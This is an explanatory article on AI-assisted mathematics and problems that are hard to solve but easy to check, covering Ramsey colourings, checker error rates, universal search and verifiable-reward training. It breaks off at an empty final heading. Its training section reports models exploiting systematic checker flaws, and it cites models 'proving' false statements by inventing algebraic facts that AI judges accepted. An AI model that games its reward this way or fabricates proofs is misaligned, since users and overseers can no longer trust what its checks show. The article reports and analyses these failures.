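# AI-assisted mathematics and problems that are hard to solve but easy to check: why they suit it, and how far they extend

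## What it means for a problem to be hard to solve and easy to check

AI-assisted mathematics is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly large language models, to find proofs, examples and conjectures. Many of its best-known results answer problems that take enormous effort to solve, but whose proposed answers a person or a short program can check quickly and reliably. Factoring is a standard example. Nobody can practically recover two 1000-digit primes from their product, but anyone given a pair of candidates can multiply them and know in a split second whether they are right, as the consultant John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*.

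### Seventeen points and eighteen points

Cut the Knot's *Ramsey's Number R(4, 4)* repeats a story from a mathematical encyclopedia about the Hungarian sociologist Sandor Szalai. He noticed that among about twenty children he could always find four who were all friends with one another, or four of whom no two were friends. He suspected a mathematical cause, and a short talk with Paul Erdős and two other mathematicians convinced him.

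Each child can be represented by a point, with a line between every two points, red if the children are friends and blue if not. The Ramsey number R(4,4) is the smallest number of points at which every red-and-blue colouring of the lines contains four points with all six lines between them in one colour. Greenwood and Gleason proved in 1955 that R(4,4) is 18, as Radziszowski records in *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994), a survey last revised in April 2026. Their theorem has two parts, that 17 points are too few to force such a foursome and that 18 are enough.

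One example is enough to prove that the lines joining 17 points can be coloured with two colours so that no four points are joined entirely by lines of one colour. There are 136 lines, so there are 2¹³⁶ possible colourings, about 9 × 10⁴⁰. A computer can check any one of them in far less than a second by inspecting the six lines in each of the 2,380 sets of four points.

Plus' *Proving that R(4,4)>17*, an article in an online mathematics magazine, gives a colouring that works. Number the points 0 to 16 around a circle. Colour a line red if its ends are 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps apart by the shorter way round, and blue if they are 3, 5, 6 or 7 steps apart. This pattern is so regular that a reader can check it without a computer:

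1. Rotating the circle changes no colours. Neither does doubling every point's number and subtracting 17s, because doubling turns the red distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 16 steps one way round is 1 step the other way.
2. Repeating these two moves carries any red line onto the line between points 0 and 1. So if an all-red foursome existed anywhere, there would be one that included 0 and 1.
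3. Its other two points would need red lines to both 0 and 1. Only the points 2, 9 and 16 have them. But 2 and 9 are 7 steps apart, 9 and 16 are also 7 apart, and 2 and 16 are 3 apart, so all the lines among these three are blue. No all-red foursome exists.
4. Tripling every number swaps the two colours, so an all-blue foursome would turn into an all-red one. That rules out blue as well.

Finding the colouring is much harder. ANU's *Ramsey Graphs*, a catalogue maintained by the mathematician Brendan McKay, lists the number of valid patterns at each size, treating two patterns as the same if they differ only in how their points are labelled. There are 1,449,166 on 12 points, 640 on 15, two on 16 and one on 17. Relabelling the points of that one pattern gives about 2.6 trillion colourings, but a random colouring has only about one chance in 3 × 10²⁸ of being among them. A computer that drew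 a billion random colourings a second would need around a trillion years, on average, to find one.

A good guess about where to look can make the search much smaller. If the colour depends only on the distance around the circle, there are eight distances and so 256 candidates, of which two work (the pattern above and its colour swap). Nothing guarantees in advance that a symmetrical colouring will work, but the guess needs no justification, because the check is the same however the colouring was found.

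This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Search* is the work of finding an answer among many candidates. A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as the person or computer that goes through the 2,380 sets here, a set of tests for a program, or a human referee. A *certificate* is an object that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly, and the 17-point colouring is a certificate for R(4,4) > 17. The colouring is also a *construction*, an explicit object with required properties, and a *counterexample*, because it refutes the general claim that every colouring of 17 points contains a single-colour foursome. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use the term *generator–verifier gap* for the difference in effort between producing a correct answer and checking one.

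The claim about 18 points, by contrast, is that every colouring contains a single-colour foursome. Eighteen points have 153 lines and so 2¹⁵³ colourings, about 10⁴⁶. No single colouring can prove the claim, and neither can a long search that finds no exception, because, as Cook asks, how does one know that one has looked hard enough?

A short argument proves the claim for all the colourings at once. Any one of the 18 points has 17 lines leaving it, and at least nine of these share a colour, say red. Greenwood and Gleason also proved that any nine points contain either three joined only by red lines or four joined only by blue lines. Among the nine points at the other ends of the red lines, there are therefore either three that form a red foursome with the starting point or four that form a blue foursome. A reader who accepts the result about nine points can check this in a minute, so in this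 case the general claim is easy to check too. But someone had to find the argument, and nothing guaranteed that it would be short.

Nobody has found one for R(5,5). In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo produced colourings of 42 points in which no five points are joined entirely in one colour, and a checker can confirm any of them by looking at only 850,668 sets of five points. So R(5,5) is at least 43. Mathematicians have lowered the upper bound from 49 in 1997 to 46 in 2023 with the help of massive computations, and the survey still gives the range 43 to 46. McKay and Radziszowski have found 656 valid 42-point colourings and conjecture that the answer is 43. Their search is evidence for 43 but not a proof, for the reason Cook gives.

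### The same gap with AI in the loop

Two results from October 2026 show how much longer it can take to find a solution than to check it. Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, raised the lower bound on R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and on R(8,10) from 343 to 345. He set the objectives and suggested strategies, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote and ran the search programs. Starting from a published 342-point colouring for R(8,10), the search took about half an hour to find a valid 343-point colouring and more than five further hours to find one on 344 points, counting only the runs that led to success. Checking each 344-point colouring takes five to eight seconds, and checking the 134-point colouring for R(6,8) takes less than a tenth of a second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro also found three valid 343-point colourings in separate chat sessions, from the prompt "Improve the Ramsey lower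 bound for R(8, 10)".

A checker is software and can have bugs. Cremer therefore reported results from two exhaustive checkers that shared no code, and ran an older, well-established program as a third. The caution seems reasonable, since Radziszowski's survey mentions at least two lower bounds in the literature, for R(3,10) and R(3,13), whose original constructions were wrong.

Tatarevic (2026), in *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)*, lowered the upper bound from 62 to 60. R(3,3,3,3) is the smallest number of points at which every four-colouring contains a triangle in one colour. Its lower bound of 51 rests on a colouring of 50 points, which a checker can confirm by looking at 19,600 triangles. To prove the upper bound, Tatarevic had to assume that a valid colouring of 60 points existed and derive a contradiction in every case. One step produced 287,542 logical formulas.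 SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, found that none of these could be satisfied, and he ran two different solvers on every formula in the proof. Checking the upper bound therefore takes a large computation and an argument that the cases cover everything. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), who used a Google system to improve nine lower bounds, write in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that an upper bound "cannot be solved by constructing a single example".

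### The tools

A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates new text, including program code and mathematical arguments. Its output can be excellent, but it can also be wrong while sounding certain. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), calls generative AI "ungrounded", meaning that it optimizes for output that looks satisfactory over output that has the required property. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was an early attempt to deal with this problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). They paired a language model with an evaluator program that scored every proposal and discarded the invalid ones, and they chose problems that are "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve".

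A *computer algebra system* is software that manipulates formulas exactly, for example by expanding a product or differentiating a polynomial. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps. Part of the check was to confirm that a certain determinant equals −2 everywhere. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) calls this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise", and computer algebra systems do exercises of this sort at once.

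*Literature search* means finding out what others have already done. In the Ramsey case, Radziszowski's survey supplied the records to beat, and earlier papers supplied the colourings from which Cremer's searches started. A checker can show that a colouring is valid, but not that it is new. Language models help because they can search by meaning as well as by keyword. In notes from the University of Michigan (2026), a mathematician recalls looking for a vector space whose dimension equals the number of spanning trees of a graph, which is hard to describe in keywords. A language model led them almost immediately to something very close, although the same notes call such searches "far from infallible". A suggested paper is easy to check by reading it. A report that no relevant paper exists is much harder to check, for the same reason that the claim about 18 points is harder to check than the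 claim about 17.

*Lean* is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) describes how the proof's author writes the definitions, the statement and the argument in a formal language, and Lean verifies the proof line by line. Tatarevic used Lean for the reasoning that reduces his theorem to the list of formulas. In *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25*, Gauthier and Brown (2024) used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove the exact value of a Ramsey number, including the upper bound, so a sceptic needs to trust only HOL4's small core. A formal proof can thus serve as a certificate for a general claim, though it takes work to write.

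### The thesis and its reach

The argument for using AI on such problems is that an unreliable source of ideas is useful wherever errors are easy to catch. Cook argues that if verifying a solution is far easier than generating one, "it's OK if an AI solution is unreliable". In a remark in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao proposes that the amount of AI automation one can use productively is roughly proportional to how stringent one's verification is.

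One question is why this should be true, and under what conditions. The random colourings above show that a perfect checker is useless if no candidate is ever right, so the source of ideas has to be good enough to succeed within a feasible number of attempts.

Opinions are less encouraging on how much of mathematics and programming can be checked quickly. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the asymmetry can vanish or reverse. A Sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Checking someone else's code by reading it can take as long as writing it, but good test cases make the check fast. In mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and *OEIS Open* (2026), which both test AI systems on open problems,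 contain the same sentence: "The vast majority of open problems have no generator-verifier gap". The reason they give is that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, like the claim about 18 points. Since the wording is identical, this is probably better treated as one judgement than as two independent ones.

Epoch AI acknowledges that *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems whose answers a program can check, favours relatively concrete problems and may leave out "theory building" because of that restriction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, similarly identifies generating ideas as the main difficulty when a check is easy and exact, while elsewhere people still have to judge what is new and significant. Neither source rules out that proof assistants could change which problems are easy to check.

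The evidence on both questions varies in weight. It comes from theory, working practice, benchmarks and systematic trials, reports of individual successes, studies of programming and mathematicians' own accounts. Tao warns that much of the public record suffers from reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". *OEIS Open* likewise objects that reports of solved problems do not disclose how many problems the AI attempted, so nobody can work out a success rate or an average cost. Cremer's paper, for example, describes the chat sessions that produced new colourings but gives no count of any that failed. Benchmarks do count failures, and can give a quite different impression. On the 113 mostly unsolved problems that Wang and colleagues assembled, most leading models scored below 10%, although the set also yielded six new results.

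## Why a reliable checker makes an unreliable generator useful

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a language model has probability p of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is about 99.3%.

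If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get a correct answer, or 1,000 when p is 0.001. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the price of a correct answer from a language model as the cost of one attempt divided by p. With checking included, the expected cost is (generation + checking)/p. At that success rate, if an attempt costs ten cents and a program checks it for a tenth of a cent, a correct answer costs about $101. If a mathematician instead spends an hour checking each attempt, at $100 an hour, it costs about $100,000, nearly all of it for checking.

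For an open problem, nobody knows in advance the probability p that a single attempt will succeed. It could be zero, because the model lacks an idea it needs or because no solution exists. Suppose someone starts out thinking that p is equally likely to be 0.001 or zero. After 5,000 failures, the probability that p is 0.001 has fallen below 1%. The 99.3% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts therefore applies only to problems within the model's reach.

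The value of p also varies widely between problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public records of a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B, on 128 mathematics problems. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries each would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern: the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts on any single problem, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures. Switching to a second model may not help much, since Iyengar found that models tend to get stuck on the same problems.

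### What an accepted answer is worth

These calculations assume a checker that never errs. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and let t be the share of correct answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a generator is right on average once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001), and the checker accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts about one right answer and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 2% of the time. If the checker accepted only one in a million wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

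| False-positive rate | Accepted answers that are right, if p = 0.3 | Accepted answers that are right, if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% |
| 1% | 98% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 50% |
| One in a million | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers is quite good on problems the model solves a third of the time, but nearly useless on problems it solves once in a thousand tries. As a rough rule, the checker's false-positive rate has to be far below the model's success rate, so harder problems need stricter checkers.

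More attempts do not solve this problem. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Its success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right, however many samples it draws. With the 5% checker and 5,000 attempts, the system has a 99.3% chance of generating at least one correct answer but a 2% chance of submitting one. Real data show a milder version of this effect. Voting among Llama-3-8B's samples levels off at about 43% accuracy on the 128 problems, even though a correct answer appears among the samples for 98% of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had earlier examined how many attempts are worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty. For GPT-4o, further attempts brought minimal benefit on a set of programming tasks.

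Bayes' rule also predicts that an accepted answer deserves less trust if it took many attempts to get one. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by having human experts re-examine answers that an automatic checker had passed. The experts found 28% of the accepted answers wrong when it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The paper attributes the errors largely to lucky guesses, meaning correct final answers with broken reasoning.

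Rejecting a correct answer does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the generator needs about 11% more attempts on average, but every accepted answer is still correct. A checker should therefore be strict, even if it rejects some correct answers.

This is why exact checkers have such an advantage over human or AI graders when p is small. A program that checks every set of four points in a 17-point colouring has no false positives unless it has a bug, and a second, independent program guards against that. A referee who accepts one in a hundred wrong arguments is careful by ordinary standards, but at p = 0.001 would accept about ten wrong arguments and one right one in every thousand.

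AI judges (language models that grade answers) accept far more than one in a hundred wrong answers. In Iyengar's data on 500 mathematics problems, eight judges accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge would raise the chance that an answer is right from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The judges also tend to err together, which limits how much a panel can help. If their errors were independent, all eight would almost never accept the same wrong answer, and about 15% of wrong answers would be accepted by at least six. In fact, a third were. More judging did help on a set of difficult science questions, where a majority vote over nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

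*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a panel of judges to be unanimous makes acceptances more trustworthy but rejects more good proofs. By the reasoning above, that is the right tradeoff for a search with a small p. Even unanimity may not be enough, though. In one *QEDBENCH* (2026) case, some models "proved" a false statement by inventing algebraic facts, and nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

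An inexact checker is still useful as a first filter. The 5% checker cuts 1,000 candidates down to about 51, which a mathematician or an exact but slow program must then check.

### Levin's universal search

An older result extends the case for guessing and checking to generators with no skill at all. The computer scientist Leonid Levin stated it without proof in a two-page paper in Russian in 1973. As *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) restates it, every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor and a comparatively small added term. A search problem here is one where a fast program can check any proposed solution.

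*Universal Search* (2003) explains the method with the example of factoring a large number:

1. List all possible programs in some fixed order.
2. Run them side by side, giving half of the computer's time to program 1, a quarter to program 2, an eighth to program 3 and so on.
3. Whenever a program prints a candidate factor, check it by division. Stop at the first one that works.

If the best factoring program is number i on the list and takes time t, the search finishes within about 2ⁱ × t, because program i gets a 1/2ⁱ share of the time. The factor 2ⁱ does not depend on the number to be factored, so on large enough numbers the search beats every method whose running time grows faster than the best program's. Nobody has to know which program is best, because checking the outputs is enough to identify a correct answer.

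The constant factor makes the method useless in practice. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives the bound as 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, multiplied by the time needed to run the program and verify its result. For a program of only 1,000 bytes, that factor is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. The checker must be fast, because the factor multiplies verification time too. It must also be exact, because the list includes every program whose output the checker wrongly accepts, and if one of those is short, the search will probably stop there.

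A better ordering shrinks the constant. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that starts from any assignment of probabilities to programs. It sets a time limit T, runs and tests each program for at most its probability times T, and doubles T if nothing works. If a program with probability P solves the problem in time t, including the test, the whole search takes at most about 4t/P. Apart from the factor of 4, this is the formula (generation + checking)/p from above.

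So a trained model can be seen as a better ordering of candidates. It still proposes many wrong answers, but it puts far more probability on the right ones than a blind list does. For example, in the 17-point colouring, the guess about symmetry raised the chance of success per try from about one in 3 × 10²⁸ to one in 128. *The New AI* describes a form of universal search that learns its ordering by raising the probability of any program that has solved an earlier problem and lowering the probability of the rest.

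Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, measures the difficulty of finding an answer by the length of the shortest program that produces it, plus the logarithm of the time needed to run that program and check the result. Each unnecessary bit in the program doubles the search time, so a fast search needs a guesser that wastes few bits. He suspects that human brains have one, because they evolved for jumping in trees yet can prove theorems. It is an open question whether any algorithm comes within a factor of ten of the best possible.

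Universal search gives every program some share of the time, so it eventually finds a solution if there is one. A language model has no such guarantee, because it may give the right answer so little probability that no realistic number of samples will contain it.

### Checks as a training signal

Sampling from a fixed model does not change p, but training the model on the results of automatic checks can raise it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a checker instead of people's ratings. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

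In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the accepted answers score about +1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. The update makes the steps in the accepted answers more likely and those in the rejected ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing. If each answer passes with probability p = 0.001, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, so this kind of training works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

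A model can be trained on problems that a program can check only by comparing answers with an answer key. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes these problems, such as competition questions, from those that anyone can check as they stand, such as code that comes with tests. The hope is that the skill carries over to new problems that have no key. Kim describes such training as a search over possible models for one whose answers pass.

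Proof assistants can check a proof without an answer key. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two Google DeepMind systems, as evidence that a model can keep improving itself when its checker never accepts a wrong proof. It also cites experiments in which models trained to convince a weaker checker wrote reasoning that people found easier to check. If that result holds more widely, training could reduce the effort of checking as well as raise p.

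Training tolerates random checker errors much better than searching does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the effect with a number J, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, errors mainly slow the learning down. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. The difference makes sense because training averages over a very large number of verdicts, whereas a search depends on one accepted answer.

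Systematic errors are another matter, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In a test on simple arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers with the word "python" drove accuracy from 86% to 0.6%, and a model trained against a susceptible AI judge ended up opening 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the overall error rate does not predict which way training will go. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the checkers for mathematics and code as exact and those for nearly everything else as proxies. Training against a proxy that accepted too much cost true performance in every run of its replication. (Code is a doubtful member of the exact group, since test suites do accept some wrong programs.)

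Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone cannot reveal this kind of failure. Suppose the checker accepts the same answers in two cases, but some of those answers are wrong in only one of them. Every reward and update is identical in both cases, so monitoring the rewards cannot distinguish them. Someone has to independently check whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. In their experiments, feeding the results of these audits back into training reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

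### Verifier's law

Wei turns the connection between checking and training into what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that five conditions hold:

1. Objective truth, in that everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed, so that checking a solution takes seconds.
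3. Scale, so that many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise, meaning that the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. A continuous reward, which ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding a Ramsey colouring satisfies all five conditions, even the fifth, because a program can count the single-colour foursomes. A random colouring of 17 points has about 74 of them on average, so a colouring with three is much better, though still wrong, and a search can lower the count step by step. Most benchmarks lack the fifth condition, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous score. He also points out that research on a single open problem does not need a method that generalizes. Fitting one problem too closely is a fault in ordinary machine learning but not here, because the method has no other problem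 to solve.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes much the same claim, and uses it to explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics and code than in creative and strategic work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides some support. It had language models check each other's solutions and found that checking helped more on Sudoku and logic puzzles, which are slow to solve and quick to verify, than on matrix multiplication, where verification offers no such shortcut.

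Later results suggest at least three qualifications. One is that the fourth condition, low noise, is not quite the right requirement, since training survives a lot of random noise but can collapse under a rare error that the model can exploit.

Another is that the improvement may not come from passing checks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model from the Qwen family gained 21 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, compared with 29 points after training on correct ones. The gains largely did not appear in other model families, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. This matters for the evidence generally because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used Qwen.

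Models also improve at tasks before any check can detect it. In the essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, successive models tried to write the code for one research experiment, and the author scored their attempts against 14 requirements. The early attempts were so far off that a checker could barely have told them apart, yet each generation got further. The author concludes that "the obstacle was the attempts, not the task". Progress on tasks that are hard to check could go unnoticed in the same way, which would make verifier's law look stronger than it is.

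The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because it covers only solvable tasks. A colouring of 43 points with no single-colour group of five would be easy to check, but if AI never finds one, that may be because none exists.

### Whether checking is easier in general

The online essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, take far longer to solve than to check. The essay argues that this shows only that checking is easier among problems where checking is easy. Its counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops. The difficulty is that a checker has to work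 on every input, including one an adversary picked to expose a weakness.

The objection applies even without an adversary, because anyone who samples thousands of candidates and keeps whatever passes will also keep those that pass only because of the checker's flaws. Rao and colleagues' figures of 28%, 35% and 49% show this happening with just a few attempts per problem. Training adds to the effect.

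A checker does not have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever it cannot confirm. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls obviously stops, and the person asking for a program can require one like that. As computed above, wrongly rejecting good answers does little harm as long as the generator can also produce answers in a form the checker can confirm.

The generator can also supply evidence. Anyone can multiply two large primes to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who has only the product would find that property very hard to confirm. Confirming it is easy when the two primes are attached as a certificate. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formally compare finding a true statement about what a program does with checking a statement that someone has supplied, and conclude that finding one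 is harder. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can certify every valid case once the cases are complex enough, and for that reason recommends attaching a certificate to each case.

One commenter adds that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can never be harder than solving, because a checker can always solve the problem from scratch. This does not guarantee that checking is easier.

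These replies work less well for claims that something is absent. If an AI system points to a security hole in a program, an engineer can usually confirm it by exploiting it. Confirming that a program has no security holes is much harder, and one participant in the discussion points out that fixing reported holes one at a time never shows that none remain. The 18-point problem presents the same difficulty, because the claim to check is that there is no exception among 10⁴⁶ colourings. The essay therefore seems right about checkers in general. Its objection is weaker against using AI on hard-to-solve, easy-to-check problems, because people can choose which problems to work on and refuse answers that come without a certificate, but it does limit how many problems qualify.

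### Expensive checks and missing criteria

Some problems fail to qualify because their criterion, though clear, takes a lot of time or effort to apply. In Wei's example of a new diet, everyone can agree on what would count as a healthier population, but the trial takes years. A 200-page proof that only a few specialists can read has the same problem. Money, patience or better tools can reduce this burden, and Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can too.

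Other tasks, such as deciding which of two explanations is more illuminating, have no agreed criterion, so a faster or more careful checker does not help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about the right answer to some questions, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict on a disputed answer contradicts somebody.

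People sometimes deal with this by writing a rubric, a list of features that a good answer should have, and training a model to satisfy it. The rubric provides a precise criterion where there was none, but it may be the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong judge was not enough, even though it did not apply its rubric more leniently as training went on. Judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

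## Which mathematical statements have a short check

People who use AI on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check can reject any answer that comes without a certificate, so it matters how many mathematical statements can have one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, partly answers this for large families of questions. For a single conjecture, its logical form is usually a better guide to whether a certificate can exist.

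### Short certificates for yes and for no

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. If the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, any such colouring is a certificate of this, and a checker needs to look at each line only once.

A family of yes-or-no questions belongs to the class NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate of this sort. More exactly, there must be a checker that meets three conditions:

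1. When the answer is yes, the checker accepts at least one certificate.
2. When the answer is no, it accepts none.
3. The length of the certificate and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube.

In the class co-NP, every no-answer has a short certificate. Three-colouring does not seem to belong to it. You could show that a graph of 100 points has no valid colouring by pointing out a clash in each of the 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, but that list would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries. If every graph with no valid colouring had a short certificate, then so would the no-answers of every other family in NP, because any question in those families can be translated into one about three-colouring. NP and co-NP would then be the same class. Most researchers think they are different, but nobody has proved it.

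Some families of statements do have short certificates for both yes and no answers. A graph has no valid colouring with two colours exactly when it contains a closed loop with an odd number of points, so one such loop proves that no colouring exists. A list of a number's prime factors is enough to prove that none is below a million, since a computer can quickly confirm that each one is prime and that they multiply to the right number.

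A claim that something is the best possible combines a yes-answer with a no-answer. A 300-kilometre route through twenty towns proves that the shortest route is at most 300 kilometres long, but the claim that no route is shorter is a no-answer. The upper bound is the easy one to check in this problem. The same is true of the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices, because any explicit method proves an upper bound. For Ramsey numbers the lower bound is the easy one, because a single colouring proves it.

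A proof that something doesn't exist can be far longer than an example showing that it does. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek coloured the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c². That colouring fits in less than a kilobyte. They also proved that no such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and their computer-generated proof was 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as large.

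NP and co-NP describe how the time needed to check an answer grows as the questions in an infinite family get larger. They are of little use for a single conjecture, which has only one answer.

### One example, one counterexample or neither

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, all open in August 2026, though some have since been solved. These conjectures show that whether a statement has a short check depends heavily on where it has "there exists" and where it has "for all".

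Problem 647 is an existence claim: there is a number n above 24 such that m plus the number of m's divisors is at most n + 2 for every m smaller than n. The number 24 has this property, since the largest such sum for m below 24 is 26, reached for example by 20, which has six divisors. If someone found a larger n with the property, a program could check it, because the condition covers only the finitely many numbers below n.

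Problem 364 is the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. Two consecutive numbers can both be powerful, such as 8 and 9. A run of three would refute the conjecture, but no number of failed searches would prove it, because the conjecture covers all numbers.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, problem 242, states that for every n above 2 there exist three different whole numbers x, y and z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. A single n with no such numbers would refute this conjecture too, but the checker would have to rule out every candidate for that n. There are only finitely many candidates, since the smallest of the three numbers has to lie between n/4 and 3n/4.

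Many statements allow neither kind of check:

- Problem 1003 is whether infinitely many n satisfy φ(n) = φ(n + 1), where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with it. The numbers 3, 15 and 104 do. "Infinitely many" means that for every bound there exists a larger example, so a million examples would not prove the claim and a long gap would not refute it.
- Problem 324 is whether there exists a polynomial f for which all the sums f(a) + f(b), with a smaller than b, are different. Mathematicians suspect that x⁵ works. But having the right example is not enough here, because confirming it means ruling out coincidences among infinitely many pairs.

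A small change of wording can move a statement from one type to another. Problem 406 is the claim that only finitely many powers of 2 have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. The numbers 1, 4 and 256 are examples. Finding a fourth would refute the stronger conjecture that 256 is the last, but it would not refute the claim that there are finitely many.

Many of Erdős's problems are about rates of growth, with an unspecified constant. Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The conjecture was that, for some positive constant c, the largest number in such a set is at least c × 2ⁿ. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} rules out any c above 7/16, but a smaller c might still work. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture, it therefore needed an argument that covers every c, however small. In its current form, the argument gives no estimate of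 how large the sets must be.

Judged only by their logical form, 16 of the 68 conjectures could be settled by a single finite object. An example would prove three of them, and a counterexample would refute the other 13. The remaining 52 need a general argument to prove or refute them.

Even when a statement has a form that a finite object could settle, that object may not exist. A single graph could have refuted problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture, so no counterexample exists. None of the five conjectures that the model resolved in Epoch AI's experiments was settled by a finite object.

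A finite check can also be long. Problem 23 claims that every graph with 5n points and no triangles can be made two-colourable by deleting at most n² lines. A counterexample would be a single graph, but confirming it requires showing that no choice of n² deletions works. According to its *open problems* page, Epoch AI dropped one problem, about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists.

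### A formal proof as a certificate

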